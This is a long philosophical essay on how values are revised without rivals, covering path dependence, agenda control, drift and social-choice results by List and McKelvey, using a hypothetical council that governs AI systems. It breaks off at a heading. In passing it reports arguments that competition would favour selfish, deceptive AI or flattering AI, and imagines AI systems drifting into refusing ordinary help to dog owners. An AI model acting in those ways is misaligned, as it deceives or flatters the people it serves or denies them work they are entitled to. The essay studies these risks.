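# Value reflection without rivals: path dependence, manipulation and drift

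## Value reflection and the role of rivals

Value reflection is the revision of what one values by thinking, learning and arguing, alone or in a group. A person who gives up meat after reading about factory farms has done it, and so has a parliament that abolishes the death penalty after a long debate. In 1971 the American political philosopher John Rawls described the goal of such reflection as reflective equilibrium, the state in which a person's judgments about cases and their general principles fit together after each has been adjusted to the other. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, seeking this equilibrium is the dominant method in moral and political philosophy, and most philosophers who present a principle and then test it on examples use it, whether or not they mention it.

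Suppose Maria believes that the right act is always the one that produces the most total wellbeing. She then considers a sheriff who can stop a deadly riot by hanging a man he knows to be innocent. Her principle seems to imply that he should do it, but she is sure he should not. She can amend the principle, perhaps by adding that nobody may punish the innocent, or she can keep it and accept the hanging, which philosophers call biting the bullet. Either way, she tests the resulting view against the next case, and she stops when her principles and her verdicts no longer conflict.

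The method doesn't determine whether Maria should give up the principle or her verdict. If she considered the sheriff case before she had ever heard of the principle, she might keep her verdict. If she considered it after defending the principle in print for ten years, she seems more likely to give the verdict up. Rawls granted that the "course of reflection itself" may affect the principles a person ends up with, but he set the matter aside. This influence is called path dependence, meaning that the conclusion depends on order, wording and early opinions as well as on the starting values and the arguments. Two kinds are fairly easy to measure. An order effect is a change in judgment caused only by the order in which cases or arguments come up, and a framing effect is a change caused only by wording that leaves the facts the same.

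A philosopher can probably live with some path dependence in her own views, since other philosophers will tell her where she went wrong. Path dependence is more serious if one group's conclusions direct very powerful machines and nobody outside the group can push back.

### Ending competition without fixing values

Some people who worry about advanced AI want values to be worked out with few or no rivals, because they fear that competition would select against good values. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argued that companies and armies will adopt whichever AI systems work best for them, that the systems which spread will tend to be selfish and deceptive, and that a system able to edit its own values gains an edge by caring only about its own spread. Beauty and friendship would then disappear because they take up resources. Millidge (2026), in the talk *When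 Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values*, traced a similar fear back to Scott Alexander's essay "Meditations on Moloch". AI systems copy themselves very quickly, so competition among them could become harsh enough to eliminate every value that doesn't help them compete. Carlsmith (2025), in the talk *Can goodness compete?*, raised the possibility that the problem would remain even if engineers learn to make AI systems do what their owners intend. People who care about consciousness or preventing suffering might still lose to what Carlsmith calls "locust-like" values, which seek growth and power for their own sake.

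Researchers disagree about how near the danger is. The biologists and AI researchers Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry want the reproduction of AI systems to stay under centralized human control, which they think must be "absolute and complete", according to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research. Boudry (2026), in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral*, replied that selection need not produce selfishness, because the outcome depends on the selection pressures and on who controls reproduction. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) makes a stronger version of this reply, arguing that people select AI systems for usefulness, so the likely vice is flattery rather than a wish to dominate. Flattery would be a bad trait in a machine that helps people examine their values, but it is a different problem. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, answered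 that human breeders can go wrong too, since they can judge complex systems only by outward behavior, and behavioral tests can miss rare catastrophic failures.

This disagreement matters less for value reflection than one might expect. Boudry thinks that people still control which AI systems get copied, and Müller and colleagues want laws to make sure of it. Either way, somebody has to decide what the systems are for. That somebody is the incumbent, meaning whoever holds power over the process when competition ends.

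The obvious objection to any such plan is that the incumbent will freeze the values of the day. This is called lock-in, a state in which nobody can change the values or institutions in practice. Hendrycks raises the objection himself, although he wants humanity to halt the evolution of AI systems. Racist, sexist and anti-gay views were far more common in the 1960s, and AI systems built then would have absorbed them. People in sixty years may see equally bad flaws in today's norms.

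Part of Hendrycks's answer is an automated "moral parliament," in which an AI system simulates delegates for rival moral theories. Each theory gets seats in proportion to how likely people think it is to be correct. If they give utilitarianism 40 percent, Kantian ethics 30 and virtue ethics 30, those are the shares of seats. The delegates bargain and vote, and the system acts on the outcome. A utilitarian bloc that wants to replace humans with happier digital minds might drop the plan in exchange for a Kantian promise to support human wellbeing. Hendrycks presents this as a way to make catastrophe less likely, but not to rule it out.

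The more ambitious answer is to let people do the deliberating and give them plenty of time. In *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, MacAskill recalls that he and fellow philosopher Toby Ord used to promote a "long reflection", a stable period in which humanity is safe from calamity and can debate what makes a good life and a flourishing society. He now sees it as one possible example of a good waystation. We can aim for a waystation before we know our final goal, just as a teenager who has no idea what to do with her life can still tell that an education will keep her options open. On this view, we can end the race without committing to any particular values, because reflection will go on improving our values.

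### Deliberation apart from competition

*Decoupling deliberation from competition* (Christiano 2021) sets out the best-known proposal for protecting reflection from competition. Christiano uses "deliberation" to cover thinking about what one wants, learning about the world, talking, and resolving disagreements, and "competition" to cover making money, building infrastructure, running political campaigns and advertisements, and fighting wars. Competition rewards people for becoming good at winning fights and for adopting whichever ideologies spread best, and he fears that faster, AI-driven competition would change humanity's values in ways nobody wanted.

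His example has two parties, Alice and Bob, who are rivals and who also have a disagreement to work out. They could pause. They would stop competing until they had finished thinking, but the pause would have to cover warfare and also any economic development that could give one of them an advantage later. Christiano considers that a tall order. Decoupling asks for less. The contest continues, and Alice and Bob arrange for the results of their deliberation not to depend on who is winning it. (A pause is the special case in which the deliberation finishes before the competition starts.)

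People can only partly keep competition from changing their values. If two rivals, Alice and Bob, fight each other for years, they will be different people afterwards. AI could change that if it is aligned, meaning that each system really tries to do what its owner wants. Alice's systems would earn money, defend her and gather influence that she can use for almost any purpose, and Bob's would do the same for him. Alice and Bob could then think at their own pace, protected from the conflict, and tell their systems how to use these resources once they know what they want. For this to work, Alice's systems must compete about as well as anyone else's and keep her safe in the meantime. If the systems are misaligned, competition and values become more closely linked than before, and the most capable systems shape the future according to whatever goals they happen to have.

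Christiano does not think deliberation can be fully separated from competition, mainly because of persuasion. Alice and Bob need to talk, because each knows things the other does not, and Alice can't properly evaluate Bob's view until she has heard it from someone who takes it seriously. But talking also gives each of them a motive to filter what they say, to mislead, and to play on the other's fears. Since a smarter party manipulates better, each also has a motive to race to become smarter, which brings competition back into the deliberation. They could think separately for a long time, but then they would stop learning from each other, and either might return as an adversary. They could also agree to ban some kinds of manipulation. Christiano suggests both and still expects the result to be messy.

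He was less worried about a second leak, through bargaining power. Alice and Bob would have liked to promise each other decent treatment while neither knew who would win. If they talk slowly while their machines compete at full speed, the winner may be obvious before they agree on anything, and by then the winner has much less reason to make that promise.

### The check that rivals supply

In the same post, Christiano describes a drawback that even a perfect decoupling would have. He imagines a community that reasons so poorly that its members keep making factual errors and reach insane conclusions about what to do with their resources. Normally, people with more accurate views would outcompete them. Under a perfect decoupling, what a group owns does not depend at all on how it deliberates, so the community would keep everything.

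The competitive check is the pressure that makes agents with damaging errors in belief or value lose resources or influence to rivals. If two communities start with equal wealth, but mistakes hold the first to 2 percent growth a year while the second grows at 3 percent, the first will own about 27 percent of their joint wealth after a century. After decoupling, it would still own half and could spend it on whatever its reasoning had led it to. Christiano finds this scary, though he remains comfortable with decoupling on balance. Wei Dai, who replied at length to the post, fears that far more would go wrong without competition.

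Competition from rivals corrects only errors that reduce an agent's resources. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example. Twenty AI agents, all running on the same language model and differing only in their written instructions, competed in a market for answers to arithmetic problems. When an agent went bankrupt, it was replaced by one with a slightly rewritten copy of a profitable agent's instructions. In one version of the market, wrong answers brought a heavy fine, and average accuracy rose from 37 to 94 percent over 25 rounds. In the other, agents were charged for the length of their output but not for mistakes, and accuracy fell from 37 to 10 percent.

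The agents never learned the payment rules, so none of them was scheming. Rewriting the instructions doesn't explain the fall in accuracy either, because in a comparison group where the researchers removed agents at random, accuracy if anything drifted up. Careful working takes more text, and text cost money, so the market selected against careful working. The researchers chose a task in which they already knew that length and accuracy go together, and mental arithmetic is very different from ethics. Still, the second market was as competitive as the first, and competition there worked against the accurate agents. Competition removes cruel or foolish values only when they put an agent at a disadvantage, and it will remove generous values for the same reason.

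### A council that nobody can beat

Suppose that the competition has ended. Under a treaty, a council of eleven people decides which AI systems run, no system gains anything by outdoing another, and all of them act on a written charter of values. Every ten years the council hears arguments and revises the charter. The members are honest and reasonably clever. No other charter is in force anywhere, so the council has no rivals. This makes it a purer case than Christiano's Alice and Bob, who still have rivals in the background. The council's reflection could go wrong in three ways, which are worth separating because different evidence bears on each and a remedy for one may do nothing for the others.

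The first revision has two items. One is the general principle that suffering counts equally whichever creature suffers. The other is a specific case, whether the AI systems should go on helping herders whose way of life depends on killing animals. If the council takes the principle first, it passes because it is hard to oppose in the abstract, and the members then feel bound to stop helping the herders. If the herders come first, the members sympathize, vote to keep helping them, and afterwards weaken the principle to fit. The same eleven people, with the same opinions at the start and the same arguments heard by the end, write opposite charters. This is path dependence, and it happens without anyone cheating; the minutes of either meeting would read like a good discussion. Giving two similar panels the items in opposite orders could expose the effect, but a council that meets once has no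 way to notice it.

In the second failure, the chair has noticed that order affects the outcome. She wants the herders cut off, knows how her colleagues think, and puts the principle at the top of the page. This is steering, which means choosing the route of reflection so that it ends where one wants. Her tool is agenda control, the power to decide which questions get settled and in what order. Her charter could match the first one word for word, so an outsider could not tell from reading it whether she had planned the result. They would have to find out who set the order and what that person hoped for. Her tactic relies on path dependence, since reordering items achieves nothing with people whom order does not affect. But she could still steer a council that was immune to order by deciding which witnesses the members hear or which AI system writes their briefings.

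Values drift when they change cumulatively in a direction nobody chose and no reason supports. This can happen without a plot or an unlucky meeting. The council might have kept an exception for the herders, only for the drafters to trim a few words from it at every revision because stricter language sounds more serious. Members pick successors who talk as they do. After ten revisions, the AI systems refuse to help anyone who keeps a dog, though the council never debated that change. In his replies to Christiano, Dai suggested that the standards by which people reason can drift in a similar way, because beliefs serve partly as signals, as clothes do, and so can change as fashions do. He added that new technology can unsettle those standards without anyone intending it.

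A large change in values does not by itself show drift. Attitudes to race and sex have changed a great deal since the 1960s, and for good reasons. But someone has to judge whether reasons supported a given change, and the council that does so a century later will use standards that may also have drifted.

A rival council with its own charter would help with some of these problems more than others. If it had taken the two items in the other order, everyone could at least see the difference between the charters. The rival would also resist drift once the drift became expensive. But helping or abandoning the herders costs a rich council almost nothing, so a rival would put hardly any pressure on that decision, and the chair could steer it as she pleased.

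She might also add an agenda item on whether to keep revising the charter at all. If her colleagues agree that the charter is finished, the result is lock-in, and the order of two items at a single meeting will have permanently determined how the machines treat animals.

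## Philosophical arguments that reflection has no single endpoint

A natural response to the council's two opposite charters is that at least one is a mistake, and that the right charter is the one the members would write if they knew everything relevant and thought it through properly. Philosophers have worked on a version of this idea for decades, mostly as a theory of what is good for a single person. If the idea succeeds, each person's reflection has one correct endpoint, and path dependence is just a failure to reach it.

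### What a fully informed person would want

The simplest theory that ties a person's good to her desires is that whatever she wants is good for her. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, traced how philosophers moved away from it. A man may want a strong drug because he doesn't know its long-term effects, so the theory should refer to what he would want if he knew the facts. But he might know the facts and fail to understand them. Even understanding may not be enough, since he can read everything about two films and not know how either will affect him until he has watched it. The ideal judge of his good therefore has to know all the lives open to him, understand them, have experienced them, and reason correctly from his goals.

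The philosopher Richard Brandt defended a theory of this kind in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979). He asked which desires would survive what he called cognitive psychotherapy, in which a person repeatedly and vividly brings the relevant facts to mind. Peter Railton altered the theory in 1986 because an uneducated laborer might learn mathematics on his way to full information and come to love proving difficult theorems, yet it would not follow that proving them would be good for the actual laborer. In Railton's version, the informed self is therefore an adviser who considers the laborer's actual situation and decides what he would want the laborer to want.

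The adviser's history can still affect the advice. Shemmer imagines an adviser who converts to a religion while informing himself, which the evidence permits but doesn't require. He now wants the actual man he advises to convert too, and the man can reasonably refuse. Another adviser could learn the same facts, stay secular and recommend the opposite. Both are fully informed, so the theory needs a further reason to prefer one.

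### Judges who change as they learn

In the mid-1990s, David Sobel and Connie Rosati argued that the idea of a fully informed judge is incoherent. Rosati's *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995) began with choices, such as the one between a religious and a secular life, where each option would turn the chooser into a different person with different loves and hates. Norlin (1995), who reviewed the paper, contrasted such choices with choosing an ice cream flavor. Someone who tries licorice and then peach can compare them because her tastes stay the same. Someone choosing between a life of close sympathy with others and a life of obtuseness is choosing which sensibilities to have. To understand how a tactless person hurts her friends, the judge must feel for the friends, but to understand the tactless life from the inside, she must not. A judge who could do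 both would be so "chameleon-like", in Norlin's phrase, that she would have no personality left with which to prefer either life.

Sobel's "Full Information Accounts of Well-Being" (1994) concerns how a judge could collect the experiences at all. Gwern's *Against utilitarianism*, a reconstruction by a pseudonymous essayist, distinguishes a judge who lives the possible lives one after another from a judge who forgets each life before starting the next. Suppose Ana has to compare the life of a nun who never leaves her village with the life of a war reporter. If she remembers everything and lives the reporter's life first, she enters the convent with memories of shelling and never finds out what it is like for a woman who has seen nothing else. If she lives the nun's life first, she goes to war as a former nun. The order affects both what she learns about the second life and who she is when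 she compares the two.

Forgetting removes that problem but creates another. The nun ranks the two lives by a nun's standards and the reporter ranks them by a reporter's, so whoever combines the rankings needs standards of her own. Bykvist's *Well-Being and Changing Preferences* describes a smaller case with the same structure. A woman knows that if she marries she will prefer being single, and that if she stays single she will prefer being married. Her standard changes with her choice, even though she isn't missing any information.

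These objections have good replies. Norlin thought Rosati had shown that the ideal adviser is hard to imagine, but not that she is impossible. Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, suggested that a person's ideals about whom to become are already among her present motives, so an informed version of her can use them to compare different lives. Gwern pointed out that Sobel's argument relies on a judge who never errs. If some error is tolerable, a judge who remembers too much or occasionally contradicts herself may do well enough. A commenter on the same post observed that nobody needs a perfect judge to rank a day with a good book above a day of being beaten by angry baboons.

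That seems right for a person who wants advice about her own life. But allowing imperfect judges, as the replies do, means giving up the single endpoint, because there are many such judges. They will agree about the baboons but may well disagree about the nun and the reporter. The case of the herders looks more like that of the nun and the reporter, and in such cases the theory doesn't determine which judge to follow.

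### Choosing how to idealize

*On the limits of idealized values* (Carlsmith 2021) extended the problem from full information to every way of idealizing a person. Carlsmith criticizes the view that something is valuable for you if, and because, you would value it after some ideal process of reflection, which had been roughly his own best guess. He compares people with Clippy, an imaginary robot whose goal of making paperclips is stored in a slot in its program. Engineers can make Clippy smarter and better informed, then check that the goal is still in the slot. People instead have a tangle of habits, wishes and principles that the ideal process is supposed to turn into values, so nobody can check the process by asking whether it preserved their values.

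The philosopher David Enoch, in a passage Gwern quotes, made a related point by comparing reflection to a watch. We want a watch to have a charged battery because the time doesn't depend on what the watch shows. If the time were whatever the watch showed, a dying battery could never make the watch wrong. Similarly, if conclusions are right because a process of reflection reached them, it is hard to explain why a calm and informed process is better than a hasty one.

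Carlsmith illustrates this with Galaxy Joe, an imagined descendant of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. Galaxy Joe's ideal world is full of tiny mirror-like machines that bounce light around. He thinks it probably isn't conscious, and he can't explain its appeal to an ordinary human. Carlsmith could create a world of happy puppies instead, but Galaxy Joe warns him that this would be a terrible mistake. Galaxy Joe may see something precious that Carlsmith cannot, or his values may have become alien. A more ordinary example is a novel that contains no falsehoods or logical errors but regularly turns altruists into egoists. An altruist who hears about the novel regards its effect as a kind of brainwashing, but after reading it she regards the change as an insight.

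A way to pick the right process would settle such cases, and Carlsmith looks for one in three places. One is the facts alone, which might settle the choice if, for instance, the process had to use full information. But two versions of him that read everything in different orders might end up with different values, and both would still have to decide how far to trust simple principles over intuitions. On the view he is examining, there is no independent truth about value, so they couldn't check whether simpler principles tend to be true, as scientists can with theories.

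He could instead follow his present preferences about how to reflect. People are divided about this too, and their answers might depend on the weather, their breakfast or the last book they read. Those preferences also seem open to criticism. A man who endorses a method and then learns that it would make him give up something he cherishes can reasonably begin to doubt it.

The remaining option is to ask which process a person's idealized self would choose. This is circular, because defining the idealized self already requires choosing a process, and nearly any process can pass this test. A woman brainwashed into caring only about paperclips will approve of the brainwashing, because it led her to care about paperclips. Approval of a process after going through it is therefore very weak evidence in its favor, which is a concern for anyone who hopes to monitor reflection by asking participants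 whether they are satisfied.

Carlsmith concludes that the choice falls back on the person as he is now. His possible selves can advise him, but he has to decide which of them to listen to, how far, and when to stop. The argument doesn't prove that ideal reflectors would diverge, and Carlsmith allows that they might converge. But it does undermine the promise that a council can end competition without committing itself to any values. The council has to pick a procedure for reflection, and the incumbent's present values will influence which one it picks.

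### Acting only where wishes agree

In 2004 the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed coherent extrapolated volition as a goal for a very powerful AI. His starting example is a person who picks box A because she thinks it holds a diamond, when the diamond is in box B. In one sense she wants box B. The AI would make this kind of correction for all of humanity by working out what people would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had grown up further together. It would act on those wishes where they agree, and hold back where they conflict or where its predictions are too uncertain.

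This responds directly to the problem with the charters. If what happens to the herders depends on the order of the agenda, the extrapolated wishes should diverge, and the AI would not impose either answer. The programmers also don't get to write the charter themselves.

Whoever sets up the process still has to write the extrapolation. The phrase about the people we wish we were relies on our present wishes, which Carlsmith found to be divided. Yudkowsky did not require unanimity, so someone also has to decide how much agreement is enough. His proposal reduces the designers' power but leaves them a good deal of it. Its usefulness also depends on how much people would still agree about after extensive reflection.

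### Random walks and free parameters

Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay by Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill, gives reasons to expect that people would agree about much less in the future than they do now. Nearly everyone today favors health and wealth, which are useful for almost any purpose. Someone who thinks that only pleasure matters and someone who thinks that only getting what one wants matters will both welcome a cure for malaria. With far better technology, they could pursue their aims much more precisely. The first might work towards uniform bliss in which people have hardly any preferences, which the second would find close to worthless.

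Some of today's agreement also comes from pressure by other people. The Mormon church endorsed polygamy until 1890, when its president, after intense pressure from the US federal government, announced a revelation against it. Most Mormons now disapprove of polygamy. People conform partly to trade with those who disagree and to avoid conflict with them. An incumbent without rivals would have little such reason to conform.

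Moorhouse and MacAskill compare moral reflection to a walk. Two people who set off from the same spot and walk ten metres must still be close together, but that tells us little about where they will be after a hundred miles. If their directions differ by a single degree, they will be 17 centimetres apart after the ten metres and about 1.7 miles apart after the hundred. In this version, all of the distance comes from a difference that was there when they started. The Forethought essay also pictures reflection as a partly random walk, in which chance determines some of the steps. Two walkers who start with identical values then drift apart as well, which is path dependence in the sense used here. (According to a footnote in the Forethought essay, the expected gap in a simple model grows with the square root of time.)

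This illustration assumes its conclusion, because the walkers' steps are independent and nothing pulls them back together. People sometimes do come back together, for example when they discover that they were arguing over a factual mistake. Moorhouse and MacAskill accept this and expect AI advisers to clear up many such mistakes. They doubt that the advisers will remove the rest of the disagreement, partly because people may pick advisers who share their outlook, as politicians do. People's views could also converge on a moral truth, if there is one they can discover.

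Their more detailed argument concerns "free parameters", the open settings that a moral view has to fill in. Two people who both become classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness as possible, still have to agree on what happiness is, which kinds of brain or machine produce it most efficiently, and which experiences are best, including some that nobody has had yet. Two people who both accept several kinds of value also need to agree on the exchange rates between them. As a rough illustration, if there are twenty such settings and two people have an independent 90 percent chance of agreeing on each, they will agree on all twenty about 12 percent of the time.

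The procedure for reflecting also leaves some choices open. When an intuition conflicts with a principle, one person trusts the intuition, another trusts the principle, and a third doesn't mind the inconsistency. They may also differ about which arguments count as persuasive and how far reflection may take them from where they began. In the sheriff case, Maria has to make some of these choices before she can say what it would mean to resolve her problem correctly.

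How much this matters depends on how closely values have to agree. Moorhouse and MacAskill think that only a narrow range of futures comes close to the best one, so a small difference in values can lose most of the value that was possible. Someone who would be happy with any peaceful and prosperous world can accept many of the same differences. Some readers of Moorhouse and MacAskill's draft replied that, after reflection, they expect to want other people to get what those people want. The Forethought essay compares this expectation to that of a six-year-old who is sure that she and her classmate will be best friends forever.

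### Keeping what many paths share

A person or a council could apply Yudkowsky's principle without a superintelligent machine, by reflecting many times by different routes and keeping only the conclusions that nearly all the routes share. Carlsmith sees some value in this. Hardly any of his plausible idealized selves would devote the world's resources to eating bricks or torturing cats, so he can call those things mistakes without knowing which self is the ideal one. The method looks like quite good protection against monstrous conclusions. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect AI to let each person run billions of such reflections, from different starting points and by different methods.

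It is less helpful with the herders. If half the routes lead to helping them and half to cutting them off, the AI systems will still do one or the other. Keeping the current policy favors the herders if the systems already help them and hurts them otherwise. Whoever sets the default therefore decides the question, and a chair who understands this can steer the outcome without changing the agenda.

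Someone also has to decide which routes count. Adding routes, perhaps including one through the egoist novel, will probably leave fewer conclusions that they all share, while excluding routes presupposes that they are illegitimate. Agreement across routes removes the accidents of any single route, but it cannot correct errors the routes share, such as a prejudice that all the participants started with. A council of slaveholders might reflect in a hundred different orders and neglect the interests of the slaves every time.

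### Paths that people choose for themselves

Another reply accepts the divergence but denies that it's a defect. In one of Carlsmith's examples, a man meets Suzy, who loves the Stoics, likes cryptocurrency and is about to begin a medical residency in Delaware. He moves there with her, reads Seneca and makes libertarian friends. If he had met someone else, he would now have different values. Few of us would call his values mistaken for that reason, and most people's attachments to their families and home towns are just as accidental. Carlsmith thinks that people partly create themselves by choosing. On this view, the man helped create his values by choosing his path, and the question of which of his possible lives contained the correct values may have no answer.

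This is persuasive about the man in Delaware, because he made the choices and mostly lives with the results himself. Authorship excuses much less path dependence in the council's charter, because the charter binds the herders, who chose neither the order of the agenda nor the council's members. If the chair arranged the order, even the other ten members did not really choose what they signed. And when values drift, nobody has chosen the direction.

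### A test for harmful path dependence

If some path dependence is harmless, a council needs a way to recognize the harmful kind. One test is to tell people what tipped their conclusion and ask whether they still accept it. In an example from Carlsmith that clearly fails this test, Betty feels passionately about a cause because she wants to impress her friend Beatrice, but she doesn't know this and would reject the feeling if she did. The man in Delaware, reminded that he reads Seneca because of Suzy, will probably go on reading him.

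Applying the test to the council means telling its members that the herders lost because the principle came first on the agenda. If the members are embarrassed and want to hear the items again, the order did harm. If they stand by the result, they should be able to explain why that order was better, perhaps because sympathy for people they had just met would have distorted their judgment of the animals. They need a reason because other people bear the consequences. Shemmer similarly requires the ideal adviser to give only advice that someone the person being advised reasonably trusts could, at least in principle, see to be justified.

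Brainwashing is the obvious difficulty. An altruist who becomes an egoist after reading a novel will say that the novel opened her eyes. The test should therefore also consult her earlier self, who has not yet read the novel but has an accurate forecast of what it will do to her. If both selves accept the change, it is probably harmless, and if both reject it, it is harmful. If they disagree, the test has identified the dispute but not settled it, and the council would be wise not to do anything irreversible based on the later self's view.

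Carlsmith discusses another clue, which he credits to Carl Shulman. If a method of persuasion would have worked whatever view it was used to promote, that counts against it. For example, if a chair can get any policy passed by listing it first, a policy's passing is no evidence of its merits. The clue isn't conclusive, because a child would also have become attached to a different home town, and that doesn't necessarily count against the attachment.

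The test works only if somebody knows what tipped the conclusion, and a chair who is steering the discussion will not reveal it. Slow drift is even harder to test for. Each council can accept its own small revision in good conscience, even though the first council would have been appalled by the tenth charter, and probably nobody recorded why the wording kept changing.

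## Formal models of order, agenda control and drift

When the council heard about the herders first, the members' sympathy affected how they judged the principle. We might expect calmer people with settled, consistent opinions to write the same charter whatever the order. Formal models are a good way to test this, because a modeler can give everyone fixed opinions and change only the order of business.

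### Three members and three statements

Suppose the council leaves the question of the herders to a committee of Ines, Jonas and Kofi, who have to rule on three statements:

- p: an animal's suffering counts as much as a person's.
- q: the herders could live decently without killing animals.
- r: the AI systems should stop helping the herders.

All three members agree that r holds exactly when p and q both hold. They hold these opinions:

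| | p | q | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ines | yes | yes | yes |
| Jonas | yes | no | no |
| Kofi | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each member's opinions are consistent, but the majority's are not, since the majority accepts p and q and rejects the conclusion that follows from them. Lawyers call this the doctrinal paradox because it can arise in any court where several judges vote on the separate parts of a case.

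The committee needs a consistent charter, so it takes the statements one at a time and treats every decision as binding. It votes on a statement only if its earlier decisions don't already settle it. If p and q come first, both pass and r follows, so the herders lose their help even though two of the three members want them to keep it. If r comes first, the committee rejects it. If it takes p second, it accepts p and then has to reject q, because p and q together imply r. If it takes q second instead, it accepts q and has to reject p.

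The six possible orders produce three different charters, with two orders leading to each. In every order, the committee overrules its own majority on the last statement, and the finished charter matches one member's opinions exactly. That member is Ines if r comes last, Jonas if q does, and Kofi if p does. A chair who has seen the table can therefore decide whose opinions become the charter just by choosing the last statement, without any member changing their mind or voting dishonestly.

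Settling the reasons, p and q, before the conclusion, r, is a sensible rule for a court whose law already fixes which findings lead to which verdict. It is less convincing for reflection on values, where people often feel surer of a verdict than of any principle behind it. Maria was surer that the sheriff must not hang an innocent man than she was of her principle about wellbeing, and reflective equilibrium has no rule for which she should settle first.

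### When order can change the verdict

List (2004), in *A Model of Path-Dependence in Decisions over Multiple Propositions*, proved that when past decisions bind later ones, certain failures of rationality in a person or group are necessary and sufficient for order to matter. The working-paper version, List (2002), contains the details. Two orders can lead to opposite verdicts on a statement if and only if, among the statements the person or group would accept if each came up alone, one consistent set implies the statement and another consistent set implies its denial. The committee meets this condition because p and q together imply r, and the majority also rejects r directly. Whichever set comes up first then constrains the later decisions. If all the individually accepted statements are consistent with one another, no earlier decision can force a verdict that contradicts another.

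A single person can meet the condition too. List imagines a man who finds each of five claims plausible on its own: (1) young people should be free to choose their path after school; (2) compulsory national service reduces youth crime; (3) national service is justified; (4) it is not justified if young people should be free to choose; and (5) it is justified if it reduces youth crime. Using only valid logic, he ends up against national service if he starts from the claim about freedom. If he starts from the claim about crime, the same logic leads him to support national service and conclude that young people should not be free to choose.

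List points out that someone rational enough to hold consistent opinions and accept everything they imply is immune to this. But such a person has little need of reflective equilibrium, a method for people whose principles and verdicts conflict. Maria's conflicting opinions give her a reason to reflect, and they also make her conclusion depend on the route.

The order in which a group considers questions can affect its conclusions even if every member is perfectly rational. List considered methods that combine the members' votes statement by statement, treat all members equally, and always reach a verdict on everything. He proved that under any such method, order affects the outcome for at least one combination of consistent opinions. Order may not matter in a particular meeting, but the council can't choose a voting rule of this kind in advance and be sure that order will never matter.

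The council could avoid the problem by giving up one of these requirements. It could let one member decide everything, which removes the order effect but also removes everyone else's influence. Or it could require a larger majority. If more than two-thirds of the members accept each of three statements, fewer than a third reject each one, so at least one member accepts all three. Her opinions are consistent, so the three statements must be consistent too. A council of eleven would need eight votes. But the threshold rises with the number of connected statements. With twenty statements, the council would need more than 95 percent, so all eleven members would have to agree. It would then leave many questions undecided, and whoever sets the default would settle those.

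The last way out depends on the members' opinions. Suppose they can stand in a line so that, on every statement, those who accept it are all to one side of those who reject it. List showed that the majority's opinions are then those of the member in the middle, and the order in which the statements are considered makes no difference. Ines, Jonas and Kofi can't form such a line. Each of them disagrees with both of the others on one statement, so all three would have to stand at one of the line's two ends. If Kofi rejected q as well as p, the three could line up with Jonas in the middle, and the group would adopt Jonas's opinions in any order.

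### Honest votes and false reasons

Fixing the order permanently prevents a chair from tampering with it, but List showed that members may then have a reason to vote dishonestly. Suppose the committee must always vote on p, then q, then r. Kofi believes q, but he can see that if he votes for it, the herders will lose their help. If he cares more about the herders than about q, he will vote against q, and the committee will then reject r, as he wishes. Jonas could get the same result by voting against p.

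Kofi's lie also puts a false reason into the charter, which now records that the herders could not live decently without killing animals, although two of the three members believe they could. The next council will take this as a finding and build on it. List proved that if order has no effect on the result, no single member can gain by misreporting an opinion. The proof assumes that extra votes for a statement never hurt it and that members prefer outcomes closer to their own views. Removing path dependence would therefore also protect the record that later reflection relies on, while fixing the order would not.

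### What a chair can do with amendments

List's committee can never reopen a decision. A council that wants to keep reflecting might prefer a rule that lets any new proposal replace the current charter if a majority favors it. That rule gives the chair a different kind of power.

Suppose the charter now contains two numbers, the land that the herders may use (in thousands of square kilometers) and the years until the council next reopens the charter. Ines wants 0 and 10, Jonas 10 and 10, and Kofi 5 and 19. We plot these as points on a graph and assume that each member prefers whichever proposal lies closer to their own point. The current charter is (5, 13), a compromise near the middle. The chair proposes three amendments, one after another. The table gives the distance from each proposal to each member's favorite point, so smaller numbers are better.

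| Charter (land, years) | Ines | Jonas | Kofi | Who votes for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 13), at the start | 5.8 | 5.8 | 6.0 | |
| (1, 15) | 5.1 | 10.3 | 5.7 | Ines and Kofi |
| (10, 20) | 14.1 | 10.0 | 5.1 | Jonas and Kofi |
| (9, 1) | 12.7 | 9.1 | 18.4 | Ines and Jonas |

At each step, two of the three members sincerely prefer the amended charter to the one it replaces, but all three like the final charter less than the original.

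This is a small case of a theorem from McKelvey (1976), *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control*. When voters choose among options that differ on two or more scales, the chair can lead them from any option to any other by a chain of majority votes, except in the rare case where some option loses to no other. McKelvey (1979), *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models*, extended the result from preferences based on simple distance to any that vary smoothly enough, provided that no two voters' preferences coincide locally.

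*Limits on Agenda Control in Spatial Voting Games* (Feld, Grofman and Miller, 1989) sets out the favorable conditions the chair also needs. The chair must know what every member wants. In each vote, members must choose the option they prefer without looking ahead to later votes, even if they can hardly tell the options apart. The chair must also be free to propose as many amendments as it takes, however different each one is from the last.

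The theorem does not hold if the options vary on only one scale. Preferences are then usually single-peaked, meaning that each person has a favorite value and likes other values less the farther they lie from it. If the charter contained only the land figure, Kofi's 5 would defeat every alternative, because Ines would join him against anything higher and Jonas against anything lower. The chair could not move the committee away from 5 with any agenda. Shepsle (1979), in *Institutional Arrangements and Equilibrium in Multidimensional Voting Models*, therefore considered voting on one scale at a time. Ines, Jonas and Kofi would settle on 5 for land and 10 for years in either order. The chair would still have influence if she could decide how to divide the subject into scales, since a different division can produce a different compromise.

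Real disagreements about values rarely fit on one scale. Some defenders of democracy hope that discussion makes voting paradoxes less of a problem, but Ingham (2013) found neither good theoretical grounds nor solid evidence for this.

### How far the chair can go

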